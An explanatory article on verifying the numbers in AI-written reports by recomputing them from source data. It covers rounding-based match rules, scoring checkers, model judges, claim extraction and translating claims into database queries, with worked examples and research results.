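# Checking the numbers in AI-written reports by recomputing them

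## What does it mean to recompute a claim?

Recomputation is a way to check the figures in a written report. To check a statement such as "sales rose 8.6%", a person or program goes back to the data behind it, calculates the growth rate again with ordinary code, and compares the result with the reported number. Auditors and editors have long done this by hand. It matters more now that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write financial summaries, news copy and whole research papers, because their wrong figures can appear in sentences that read as smoothly as those with correct ones.

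Readers do miss such errors. Gaetano (2026) reported in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* that 84% of executives trust AI to be accurate, while 26% said that AI errors had reached their board or an outside audience. Databox, which sells analytics software, surveyed more than 100 business users for *Using AI You Don’t Trust* (2026). In a small test, respondents saw an AI-generated business summary with three errors, next to the data needed to find them. Only 5% found all three, and 25% found none.

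### A worked example

Suppose a company had sales of $412.6 million and costs of $371.3 million in 2025, and sales of $447.9 million and costs of $394.2 million in 2026. A language model receives these four numbers and writes a short commentary that includes four statements: sales rose 8.6%, the margin widened by 2 percentage points, the margin rose 2%, and new pricing drove the gain.

Each of these is a claim, a statement in a report that is either true or false. Claims often contain a figure, though the one about pricing does not. A sentence can make more than one claim, as "sales rose 8.6% to $447.9 million" does. The source data are the table, database, filing or result file that the report is about, in this case the four numbers. Recomputation means using code to calculate the value again from the source data and comparing the result with the claimed value. A match rule sets how close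 the two must be. The outcome is a verdict that the claim is confirmed, contradicted or undecided.

The margin here is the share of sales left after costs. It was 41.3 ÷ 412.6, or 10.0%, in 2025 and 53.7 ÷ 447.9, or 12.0%, in 2026.

| Claim | Calculation | Recomputed value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales rose 8.6% | (447.9 − 412.6) ÷ 412.6 | 8.556% | Confirmed |
| The margin widened by 2 percentage points | 11.989 − 10.010 | 1.980 points | Confirmed |
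| The margin rose 2% | (11.989 − 10.010) ÷ 10.010 | 19.8% | Contradicted |
| New pricing drove the gain | None possible | None | Undecided |

The two claims about the margin use the same data and the same digit, but one is wrong by a factor of ten. A change in percentage points is the difference between two percentages, while a percent change divides that difference by the starting value. Writers often confuse the two, and a checker that confuses them in the same way will miss the error.

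The claim about pricing may well be true, but the accounts give only totals, so a checker cannot use them to separate the effect of higher prices from that of more units sold or cheaper supplies. "Undecided" means that the check did not establish whether the claim is true or false.

### How close is close enough?

The code returns 8.5555 and some further digits, while the report prints 8.6. A demand for exact equality would reject almost every rounded number, so a checker needs an allowance. The basic match rule takes it from the printed figure itself. A figure printed to *d* decimals matches if the recomputed value lies within half a unit of the last printed place:

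|recomputed value − printed value| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For "8.6%", *d* is 1 and the allowance is 0.05, so anything from 8.55 to 8.65 matches. If the model had printed "8.5%", the gap of 0.056 would have been too large. For "2 percentage points", *d* is 0 and the allowance is 0.5.

Both values must be in the same unit before they are compared, because code will usually return a growth rate as 0.0856 rather than 8.56. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) applies the half-unit rule to numbers in research papers written by AI agents. When the paper being checked prints a percentage, the program tries each stored value both as it stands and multiplied by 100, so 8.04% matches a stored 0.0804. It also widens the allowance by one part in a billion to absorb the tiny errors in how computers store decimal fractions. It skips numbers with a single significant digit, because they match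 too many unrelated values for a match to mean much. For example, any widening between 1.5 and 2.5 points would confirm "2 percentage points".

Another option is a fixed percentage, such as the 1% tolerance in *MM-ReportBench* (2026), a benchmark for reports that models write from tables. If that means 1% of the printed value, the rule gives odd results on the sales example. It would accept "sales rose 8.5%", which is bad rounding, and reject "2 percentage points", because the exact value of 1.9796 is slightly more than 1% below 2. The half-unit rule would reject "sales reached about $450 million" by a wide margin, although few readers would object to it and the 1% rule would accept it. Anyone building a checker therefore has to decide how to treat "about".

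### Which steps repeat exactly?

A process is deterministic if it gives the same verdict every time for the same claim, calculation and data. Division and comparison are deterministic in this sense, but the source data often change because companies restate the previous year's accounts and statistical offices revise their series. A checker therefore needs a copy of the source data saved when the report was written.

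The steps before the arithmetic usually lack this property. A person or program has to read "the margin rose 2%" and decide which margin it means, which year is the baseline, and whether 2% is a relative change. Many systems use a language model for this, and it may decide differently on another run. *VeriFin* (2026), which presents a framework for checking financial claims generated by models, makes the same point about earlier methods in which a model writes a small program: the computer does the arithmetic, but the program still determines which numbers go in and what happens to them.

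*MM-ReportBench* deals with the problem by voting. Three code-writing models each write and run their own query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and a claim counts as verified if at least two of the results agree within the tolerance. Voting helps when one model makes a mistake, but it helps less when two models share a misreading. If two models subtract the margins, for example, both will return 1.98.

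Fixed rules can also do the reading. The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built finds numbers by pattern matching and compares the words around them with the labels in the result files. It uses no language model, so repeated runs give identical results. However, it only looks up values that an experiment has already stored, so it would not calculate a growth rate from two sales figures.

Deterministic code can still be wrong. If it subtracts where it should divide, it will give the same wrong verdict on every run. But determinism makes the mistake possible to find, because anyone can open the record, see the subtraction and correct it once.

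### How to score a checker

Four measures recur in the research. Precision is the share of a checker's findings that are right, and recall is the share of what it should find that it does find. Both depend on whether a finding means a confirmed claim or an error, and the same checker can score very differently under the two definitions. Coverage is the share of all claims that the checker either confirms or contradicts. A false accept is a wrong claim that the checker confirms.

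Three imaginary checkers test the four claims about the company. Checker A reads every claim correctly. Checker B takes "the margin rose 2%" to mean a rise of 2 percentage points and confirms it. Checker C can handle only simple growth rates, so it confirms the claim about sales and leaves the rest undecided.

| Measure | Checker A | Checker B | Checker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision for confirmed claims | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
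| Recall for confirmed claims | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Recall for errors | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Coverage | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| False accepts | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A and B have the same coverage, but B confirmed a false statement, which coverage alone doesn't show. C makes no mistakes but leaves most of the text for the reader to check. Studies also define coverage differently. Alfaqeeh and colleagues count only confirmed claims, so Checker A would score 2 of 4 under their definition.

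For most uses, confirming a false claim does more harm than leaving it undecided, because people are less likely to check a claim that has been marked as confirmed.

### Asking a model instead

The obvious alternative to recomputing a claim is to use a model judge, a language model that takes a claim and some evidence and assesses whether the evidence supports the claim. A judge takes an afternoon to set up and works on ordinary prose, without a database or a formula. It can at least attempt to check the claim about pricing if the company's filing discusses prices.

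Firms already do a rough version of this. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some British business leaders use one AI to check another, according to research by the market research company GWI. In the same research, 56% of leaders said that they had relied on AI output for an important decision and later found that output to be incorrect or misleading. In the Databox survey, 37% of respondents had put the same question to a different AI in the previous month, and 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data. Those who recalculated caught nearly three times as many of the errors in the test as those who had asked a second AI. This is weak evidence because the sample is small, the respondents chose their own methods, and Databox has a product to sell, though the result is what one would expect.

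One objection to model judges is that they can give different verdicts on the same input. Developers can make the verdicts more consistent by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of verdicts that flipped between runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

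Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. The judges' verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% to 9.7%. The flips were concentrated in close calls. Where the main judge's verdict varied at all, it flipped about 40% of the time. The judges were mostly comparing two answers to a question, so these rates may not carry over to numerical claims, but they show that a fixed version and a temperature of zero don't guarantee a repeatable verdict.

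Mistakes that a judge makes consistently are the more serious worry, and Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested for them in *NumPert*. They took real claims about numbers from fact-checking sites, each with its evidence, and removed the summaries that gave away the answer. That left 260 true claims and 604 false ones. They then edited the numbers in the claims in six ways and asked models to judge the claims true or false.

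Three of the edits had a harmless version and a false one, shown here for the claim "sales rose 8.6%". They put the number in words ("eight point six percent", or a value 10% higher), rounded it ("about 9%" or "about 12%"), or turned it into a range ("between 8% and 9%" or "between 10% and 12%"). The other edits, which always counted as making a true claim false, replaced the number with a random one of the same length, put a minus sign in front of it, or masked its digits with hash signs.

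The main results cover GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, all at temperature zero. The headline finding is that leading commercial systems lost up to 62% of their accuracy. That figure corresponds to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged 85.0% of the original true claims correctly but only 22.9% of the same kind of claim with masked digits. This is a fall of 62 percentage points, or 73% in relative terms, the same distinction that separates the two margin claims. GPT-4o fell further under the same conditions, from 86.5% to 13.6%.

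Masking is also the edit least like an error in a real report. The models tended to treat the hash signs as a blank and fill it in from the evidence, and a claim with no number in it is arguably undecided rather than false. Random replacements are more like ordinary wrong figures, and the models caught 79% to 97% of them with no worked examples in the prompt. Values that were 10% too high and written in words were harder to catch. GPT-5 caught 86% of them, GPT-4o 73% and GPT-4o-mini 57%, so the models still accepted many false claims that a correct recomputation would expose.

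The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why. One model accepted a figure of $330,000 when the evidence gave $300,000, treating the difference as minor. Models also often mistook a minus sign for a stray hyphen. When Aarnes and Setty added an example of each kind of false edit to the prompt, detection improved, but the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 63% of the unedited true claims, down from 72%.

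Newer models still have this problem. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4 Pro, which averaged 74.0% on edits that turned a true claim false. It caught 90% of random replacements, 39% of added minus signs and 17% of masked numbers. Without the masked claims, its average would be roughly 87%. Both studies gave the models the right evidence, so the results don't include any errors a judge would make in finding it.

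Extra training works much better. Small Qwen3 models trained on edited claims reached about 98% accuracy, ahead of systems many times their size. But the skill was narrow: when the researchers changed the number in the evidence instead of the claim, the trained model scored 78% and the untrained one 91%. The trained model marked "$24.9 million" as support for "more than $25 million", apparently because the two numbers were close. Training on both kinds of change restored accuracy to 98%. Code given the right comparison does not need this training, because 24.9 > 25 is false on every run.

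Alfaqeeh and colleagues directly compared a model judge with a deterministic checker. Human annotators labelled 211 numerical results in AI-written papers and could trace 158 of them to the right entry in the experiment's files. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, saw the same passages and candidate entries as the annotators and accepted 95% of the traceable numbers. The deterministic program confirmed 49% and left the rest undecided. The program did better on the 53 numbers that the annotators could not trace, accepting 7 while the judge accepted 19. All 19 were real numbers from the wrong place, such as another experiment's result.

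The two methods make different mistakes, which is a reason to use both. On 129 claims not used for tuning, the judge and the program both accepted 52, and the annotators agreed with 51 of those. When the program reached no verdict and the judge accepted a claim, the judge was right about 80% of the time, so a person still has to check those claims.

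## How does software find the claims in a report?

Claim extraction means finding the claims in a text and recording what each one is about, so that code can look up or calculate the right value. The four statements about the company in the worked example were already short and separate, but in a real commentary they would be inside longer sentences, under headings and beside tables.

Suppose the commentary has the heading "Results for 2026" and begins "Sales rose 8.6% to $447.9 million, while costs rose 6.2%." An extractor should turn this sentence into three records.

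| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Growth in sales | Sales | Growth in costs |
| Printed value | 8.6 | 447.9 | 6.2 |
| Unit | Percent | Millions of dollars | Percent |
| Period | 2026 against 2025 | 2026 | 2026 against 2025 |
| Scope | Whole company | Whole company | Whole company |

The sentence contains only the measures, values and units. The extractor takes the year from the heading, and has to assume that growth is measured from the previous year and that the figures cover the whole company.

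### Finding the numbers

Software can do much of this step with fixed rules. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built for AI-written research papers starts from the LaTeX source, the marked-up text that many scientists use to typeset their papers. It joins the paper's files and replaces macros, which are named placeholders, with the numbers they stand for. AI agents often insert results through macros, so without this replacement the checker would find a placeholder where the finished paper shows a number such as 91.3%. The checker then removes the bibliography and collects every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It stores each one with the surrounding 160 characters or, for a number in a table, with the row label, column header and caption.

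The program ignores whole numbers because most of those in research papers are counts, labels and years. This rule also excludes most dates and section numbers, but it would work badly on a business report, where "412 stores" is a claim. A search for digits also misses amounts written in words, such as "a fifth" or "doubled".

Some of the remaining numbers are settings that the researcher chose rather than results, such as a tolerance of 0.001 or a 95% confidence level. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured the accuracy of their checker, they left out the numbers that annotators had labelled as settings or extraction errors.

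*Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning* (Smink, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses a grammar parser instead. The parser marks each number in a sentence, and the program stores the number with the phrase around it, such as "29 seasons" rather than 29. The program also rewrites the rows of financial tables as sentences so that the same rules work on them. A person checked the output on 79 texts and found that the program had correctly identified about 99% of the quantities.

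Rules like these give the same result every time, and anyone can read them to see what they leave out. They are weak on claims without digits, such as "sales reached a record" or "costs grew more slowly than sales", although code could test both against the accounts. A language model can find such claims when given a plain instruction. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use tools, prompts a model to extract all distinct, checkable claims, split compound sentences, and prefer recall over precision. The model returns each claim with a type, such as "numerical", and the text it came from. But its output varies between runs, and it may change a number or a qualifier when it rewrites a sentence.

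### Splitting sentences and deciding what is checkable

A sentence is often too large a unit to check. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) examined short biographies written by language models in *FActScore*. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. FActScore therefore breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports.

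For the human version of the score, InstructGPT first split the text into facts, and annotators corrected the result. The automated version used InstructGPT's splits uncorrected, because Min and colleagues found them close to human ones. They tested the automated version mainly by comparing its overall score with the human score, which gives little indication of how many facts the splitting missed.

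FActScore treats every piece of a text as checkable, which is reasonable for biographies, but most other writing also contains advice, opinions and examples. SAFE (2024) extended the approach to other subjects by adding a step to clarify vague references and another to discard irrelevant claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE's first two steps still produced claims such as "3.2 is a number", and that the relevance step discarded claims a checker could have verified.

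VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as claims that describe a single event or state, with the time, place and other details needed to identify it. A language model works through the text one sentence at a time, with up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence as context. VeriScore found 0.03 claims per sentence in creative stories and 2.31 in text that continued passages from non-fiction books.

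Song and colleagues then asked three people to compare the claims that VeriScore and SAFE had extracted from 120 texts. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. But the researchers left out SAFE's relevance step to save time and money, which may have made SAFE's lists look worse than they would in normal use.

In this line of work, "verifiable" usually means that a web search could settle the claim. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, adds to the definition that claims should be verifiable against reliable external sources such as Wikipedia. This is the wrong test for recomputation, because a company's sales for one week in March may appear nowhere online, yet one line of code can check them against the company's ledger. Anyone who uses such an extractor on an internal report needs to redefine "verifiable" as checkable against the source data.

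Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, introduced Claimify, which uses a language model in three steps:

1. **Selection** removes sentences, or parts of sentences, with nothing to verify.
2. **Disambiguation** looks for more than one possible reading. "Sales and costs rose in Europe and Asia" could mean that both rose in both regions, or that sales rose in Europe and costs in Asia. If the context does not settle the matter, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.
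3. **Decomposition** splits what is left into separate claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "Sales rose 8.6% [in 2026]".

Researchers disagree about how small a claim should be. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no obvious end. For example, a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags could eventually yield "California exists". Software that checks numbers by recomputing them can stop splitting when each claim contains one value or comparison that code can calculate.

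The researchers compared Claimify with other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, running every method on GPT-4o. One of them, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. GPT-4o also broke the sentences into pieces of information and judged which pieces each method had captured. The researchers call this measure "coverage". It is a form of precision and recall for finding checkable content, applied before any checker reaches a verdict.

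| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Precision for checkable content | Recall for checkable content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 96.7% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 98.6% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 81.7% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 81.2% | 92.2% |

Almost everything VeriScore extracted was checkable, but it missed 44% of the checkable content. DnD missed only 8%, but it also extracted many useless claims and some that the text did not support. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 of the sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of GPT-4o's labels for what each method had captured. However, they were testing their own system, and chatbot answers contain fewer figures than a financial report.

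Much of the later work tries to make extraction more efficient or give claims more context. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), the FaStFact system extracts claims from larger chunks of text, while VeriFact refines claims using related facts. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single agent to extract claims and check related ones together. VeriScore is still used with newer models, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it on GPT-5.

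Tests of claim extraction are not yet suited to numerical reports. EAVer's extraction score counts an extracted claim as a match if its wording is similar enough to a claim on a reference list, so "sales rose 8.6%" and "sales rose 6.8%" would probably count as the same claim. A test for figures would have to compare the value, unit and period separately.

### Restoring what the sentence leaves out

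Writers leave out words they expect readers to fill in. In "sales rose 8.6%, after 3.1% the year before", 3.1% has no noun of its own. *Where's My Head?* (2019) studied such numbers and found that a model could rely on the wrong cue. The model took the number in "a shiny new 1991" for a year because four-digit numbers usually are years, although the words before it suggested otherwise.

Time periods cause similar trouble. The meaning of "last quarter" depends on the date of the report, and a company's fiscal 2026 may end in March. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to turn time expressions into code. It failed on a phrase comparing a third-quarter net loss with the year-earlier figure because it captured the separate parts but not the comparison. The system's main difficulty was finding time expressions in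 the text, rather than writing code for them.

Figures are easier to convert once the extractor has recorded their units and scales correctly. The commentary may give "$447.9 million" while the accounts have 447,900 in a table headed "in thousands", so a program has to convert both to dollars. It also has to store the printed figure's precision. One decimal place in millions gives an allowance of $50,000 under the half-unit rule, which a program could not work out from 447,900,000 alone. Converting with code is safer than using a language model, since *NUMCoT* (2024) found that language models sometimes confused hundreds of millions with billions and mishandled zeros.

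Qualifiers are the hardest to restore, and losing one can reverse a verdict. Suppose $13.9 million of the company's 2026 sales came from a business it bought that year. The report correctly says that without that business, sales rose from $412.6 million to $434.0 million, or 5.2%. If the extractor drops "without that business", the checker uses total sales, which rose 8.6%, and wrongly rejects the claim.

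| Sentence in the report | True? | What the extractor keeps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Excluding the acquired business, sales rose 5.2%" | Yes | "Sales rose 5.2%" | Contradicted |
| "Excluding the acquired business, sales rose 8.6%" | No | "Sales rose 8.6%" | Confirmed |

The second row is a false accept, although the code divided the right numbers for the claim it received.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often missing context changes the verdict on a claim. They had GPT-4o rewrite each extracted claim with as much context as possible, searched the web for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and the search engine. Even with Claimify, they differed for about 12%. Some of the difference may come from the search, because a longer claim brings up different pages.

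### Numbers attached to the wrong thing

Smink uses the term "numerical scoping error" for a number that a model ties to the wrong subject, period, unit, population, condition or source. In one example, the model wrote that only 16% of 55 bills sponsored by Democrats were substantive. According to the evidence, 24 of the 55 (44%) were substantive, and 16% was their share of all the bills that the US House had passed. In another example, the model gave a company's balance at the end of 2014 as $1,701 million, which was the balance a year earlier. The correct figure was $1,171 million.

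A model that makes such an error while writing a report misattributes a real number, reporting it as something it is not. The same kind of error during claim extraction causes the checker to test a statement that the report never made.

To measure how common these errors are, Smink had DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, check claims from fact-checking sites and answer questions about company reports. One annotator then read 79 of the model's chains of reasoning alongside the evidence.

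| | Fact-checking | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Texts examined | 38 | 41 |
| With a scoping error | 17 (44.7%) | 11 (26.8%) |
| Where that error contributed to a wrong answer | 6 | 9 |
| With an arithmetic error | 2 (5.3%) | 10 (24.4%) |

The rates are rough. A second annotator labelled about half of the texts, and agreement between the two annotators was only 0.312 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Smink resolved the disagreements afterwards. The model is also far weaker than those that now write most reports, and its working notes are not finished prose. Still, it seems likely that scoping errors are distinct from arithmetic ones in finished reports by stronger models too, and that better arithmetic won't remove them.

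*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) gives a clear example. In one word problem, a DVD breaks after 1,000 plays, and the model must work out how many plays are left on two DVDs that have been played 356 and 135 times. The right answer is 1,509. When the same facts were given in a rambling, spoken style, the model took 1,000 as the limit for the pair, subtracted correctly, and answered 509. In 11 of 20 failures the researchers examined, the model had dropped a fact or tied it to the wrong thing.

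Models don't reliably spot these errors either. Smink gave a larger model the correct answer to each question and asked it to find the errors. It found 7 of the 17 scoping errors in the fact-checking texts and 3 of the 11 in the financial ones. The model also seemed to infer errors from the outcome. Over the full set of fact-checks, it reported scoping errors in 42% of the texts with a wrong verdict but only 5% of those with a right one, while the human annotator had found them about equally often in both groups.

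A more structured version used a rule-based program to list the quantities, then asked the model about each one. For 78% of quantities in the fact-checking texts and 77% in the financial ones, it correctly judged whether the model had used the quantity in the right context. The program had found 99% of the numbers, so most of the remaining difficulty was in working out what they referred to.

### Missed claims

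A claim that the extractor misses is harder to catch than one it misreads, because the log has no entry for it. If the checker contradicts a misread claim, someone will look at the sentence and see the mistake. If the checker wrongly confirms it, a reviewer can still inspect the claim and the calculation in the log.

Suppose a report makes 40 claims, four of them wrong. The extractor finds 30 claims, including two of the wrong ones, and the checker flags both as wrong. The author corrects them and runs the check again, which now confirms all 30. The report is published with the other two errors, though it appears to have passed every test. The extractor's coverage is 75%, because it found 30 of the 40 claims, but a developer who counted only the extracted claims would calculate it as 100%.

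One reason to favour recall in the extraction step is that if an extractor picks up an opinion by mistake, the checker can leave it undecided with little harm. Claimify keeps bad claims out by dropping ambiguous sentences, but a checker for reports would do better to list those sentences as undecided.

Requiring two extractors to agree has a similar drawback, because it discards statements that only one of them found. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a tool that checks the arithmetic in scientific papers, such as whether the rows of a table add up to the printed total. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each extract numerical statements from the PDF, and code keeps only those where the quoted passage, the printed number and the kind of check all match. Another agent then reads the number from the passage without seeing what the first two reported. This guards well against misread numbers.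 But if each extractor found 90% of the statements and their misses were independent, only 81% would be kept, compared with 99% if the tool kept everything that either one found.

A developer can also find claims the software missed by accounting for every number in the finished text. A simple pattern search lists the numbers, and each must either belong to an extracted claim or have a stated reason for exclusion, such as being a page number. The checker marks the rest as undecided. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) applies a strict check of this kind in both directions. Every number in the typeset paper must appear character for character in a verified source document, and every headline result in that document must appear in the paper. This catches invented numbers and dropped results, but not a correct number attached to the wrong claim. Searching for numbers also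 misses claims without digits, such as "sales reached a record", so a model or a person still has to look for those.

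## How is a sentence turned into a calculation?

Once software has extracted a claim, it must work out which calculation the claim describes. Researchers call this step claim-to-query translation, because the output is usually a query, a short program that fetches or calculates a value from a database. For "sales rose 8.6%", the query calculates the growth in total sales from 2025 to 2026. If the query uses the wrong year or formula, the comparison still runs and produces a verdict.

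Programs have translated questions into queries since the 1980s. Unlike a question, a claim already contains an answer, which can help software choose between several possible queries. But that answer misleads the software if the claim is false, and nobody knows whether the claim is true until the check is over.

### Scoring thousands of possible queries

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) presented AggChecker, the first system built for this task. AggChecker predates modern language models, so it finds queries by searching and scoring. Its methods are still useful to know because each step is visible.

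Their main example comes from an article about American football on the news site FiveThirtyEight. The article said the writer's database held "only four previous lifetime bans", three for repeated substance abuse and one for gambling. The database has a row for each suspension, with the player's name, the length in games and the category of offence. Lifetime bans are entered as "indef", for indefinite, in the games column, and the words "lifetime ban" appear nowhere in the database.

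AggChecker first breaks the database into possible parts of a query. These are functions such as counting and averaging, columns of numbers, and conditions such as "games equals indef". It gives each part keywords from the names of columns and values and from a dictionary of synonyms.

It then collects the words around each claimed number and gives more weight to those closer to the number in the sentence's grammar. For the claim "one was for gambling", "gambling" has a weight of 1 and "abuse", which belongs mainly to the other claim in the sentence, has 0.5. Words from headings and nearby sentences get less weight. "Lifetime" and "bans", from the previous sentence, get 0.1 each.

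A search engine matches the two sets of keywords, and AggChecker combines the best-matching parts into candidate queries. Each candidate applies one function to one column, and can restrict the rows with conditions like "this column equals this value". The functions include counts, sums, averages, minimums, maximums and percentages. A growth rate such as "sales rose 8.6%" does not fit this pattern. Even with these limits, the databases in the trial had an average of about 38 billion possible candidates each.

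To rank the candidates for a claim, AggChecker multiplies three numbers:

likelihood of a query ∝ document prior × keyword score × match factor

An article tends to use the same kinds of calculation throughout, and the document prior reflects this. In the football article, 11 of the 13 claims needed a condition on the length of the ban. AggChecker starts with equal priors, finds the most likely query for each claim, counts how often each function, column and condition occurs in those queries, and uses the frequencies as the new priors. It repeats these steps until the priors settle. In the example, the prior for a condition on the length of the ban rose from 0.143 to 0.417, so claims with obvious keywords helped the system interpret claims without them.

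The match factor equals *p* if the query's result rounds to the claimed value and 1 − *p* if it does not, where *p* is the assumed share of claims that are true. Jo and colleagues set *p* to 0.999, which gives a matching query 999 times the weight of one that does not match.

These are three of the candidates for "one was for gambling":

| Candidate query | Document prior | Keyword score | Result |
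|---|---|---|---|
| Count the indefinite bans for gambling | 0.057 | 0.008 | 1 |
| Count all suspensions for gambling | 0.137 | 0.012 | 5 |
| Percentage of suspensions that were for gambling | 0.011 | 0.012 | 1.86 |

Based on the prior and keywords alone, the second query is more than three times as likely as the first. But only the first returns 1, so the match factor correctly ranks it highest.

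Running so many queries separately would be slow. AggChecker merges similar queries and reuses results, which cut the time for the whole trial from 43 minutes to about 2.

### What the AggChecker trial found

Jo and colleagues collected 53 articles that identified their data, from sources including the *New York Times*, FiveThirtyEight, Vox, Wikipedia and the developer surveys of the programming site Stack Overflow. They wrote the correct query by hand for each of 392 claims of the kind AggChecker supports, and asked the articles' writers about ambiguous cases.

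About 12% of the claims were wrong, and 17 of the 53 articles contained at least one error. Many of the errors were small. One article said that two politicians had given money to 64 candidates when the data listed 63, and a Stack Overflow report gave 13% for a share that should have rounded to 14%. The football article was out of date because its data had changed after publication to list four lifetime bans for repeated substance abuse instead of three.

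On its own, AggChecker ranked the right query first for 58.4% of the claims. It flagged 94 claims as wrong and caught 34 of the 48 actual errors (70.8%), so only 36.2% of its flags were correct.

Jo and colleagues designed AggChecker as an aid to a human checker, like a spell checker. It colours doubtful claims, describes the most likely query in words, and offers alternatives to choose from. In a user study, eight people, seven of them computer science majors, checked six articles, switching between AggChecker and queries they wrote themselves. They verified claims about six times as fast with AggChecker. The query they chose was among its first five suggestions 82.6% of the time.

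The six articles had only three errors in total, so the study's accuracy figures are not very reliable. People using AggChecker found all the errors, while those writing their own queries found 30%. In a separate test, 19 untrained online workers with AggChecker found 56% of the errors in one article, and 13 workers with a spreadsheet found none.

### Letting a language model write the query

Language models can write queries directly, without keyword scores or a fixed pattern. *CEDAR* (Jayasekara and Trummer, 2025) gives a model the claim, the paragraph around it and a description of the database's tables and columns. The model writes an SQL query, and ordinary code runs it, rounds the result to the precision of the printed figure and compares the two.

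Before CEDAR sends the claim to the model, it replaces the claimed value with "x", a step called value masking. It then prompts the model to think of a question whose answer is x and write a query that answers it. Jayasekara and Trummer use a claim about "the two fatal accidents" involving Malaysia Airlines to show why CEDAR needs masking.

When the model could see the value, it wrote a query that began `SELECT 2`, an instruction to return the number 2. The query also required the airline's accident count to equal 2, so it could return only 2 or nothing. Without that condition, it would have returned 2 whatever the data contained, and a query written the same way would have confirmed any other number. When CEDAR masked the value, the model wrote a query that looked up that count.

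CEDAR masks the value only in the sentence that contains the claim, so the model can still see the figure if the same paragraph repeats it. Masking also doesn't ensure that the query tests the whole sentence. According to the sentence about Malaysia Airlines, both accidents happened "this year" and were the carrier's first since 1995, but the column in the query appears to hold a total for 2000 to 2014. A match would confirm the count of two without testing either of the other statements.

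A single prompt often fails because the model has not seen the data. For harder claims, CEDAR uses an agent, a model that works in several steps and can call tools. One tool lists the distinct values in a column. The other runs a query and returns the result with a hint about whether it is close to, above or below the claimed value.

In one example, the agent has to check how many glasses of wine the average American drinks in a year. Its first query looks for "United States" and finds nothing. The agent lists the countries in the table, sees "USA", and tries again. The new query returns 84, the tool reports that the value is correct, and the agent stops.

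Agents often split a problem into parts and copy a number from one result into the next query. The last query may then contain a constant with no sign of where it came from. CEDAR works back through the earlier queries and replaces such constants with the calculations that produced them, so a reviewer can inspect one complete query.

### Cheap methods first

An agent may need many calls to a model for one claim, so CEDAR tries cheaper methods first. In the main tests, it could use a single prompt to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, or an agent running on GPT-4o or GPT-4. It could also retry a method with more randomness in the model's output.

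CEDAR uses a plausibility filter to detect when a query has failed. The filter accepts a query if its result has the same order of magnitude as the claimed value. Otherwise, CEDAR tries again or moves to the next method. The filter relies on earlier research showing that wrong figures are usually close to the right ones. A query that returns 5 million for a claimed value of 84 is therefore probably calculating the wrong quantity.

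A schedule is the order in which CEDAR tries the methods and the number of attempts it allows for each. Let *C₁* be the average cost of the first attempt and *A₁* the probability that it succeeds, and likewise for later attempts. CEDAR pays for an attempt only if all earlier ones have failed, so the expected cost per claim is:

*C₁* + (1 − *A₁*)*C₂* + (1 − *A₁*)(1 − *A₂*)*C₃* + …

The schedule succeeds unless every attempt fails, so its accuracy is:

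1 − (1 − *A₁*)(1 − *A₂*)(1 − *A₃*)…

Suppose a single prompt costs 0.2 cents and succeeds 60% of the time, while an agent costs 10 cents and succeeds 80% of the time. Trying the prompt first, and the agent only if the prompt fails, costs 0.2 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.2 cents on average. The reverse order costs 10 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 10.04 cents. Either way, the accuracy is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 92%. CEDAR estimates the costs and probabilities from a labelled sample, then searches for the cheapest schedule that meets the user's accuracy target.

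The formulas assume that attempts fail independently, but an ambiguous sentence is likely to mislead every method. Jayasekara and Trummer acknowledge this simplification, and their program favours schedules with more varied methods because a new method helps more than another retry.

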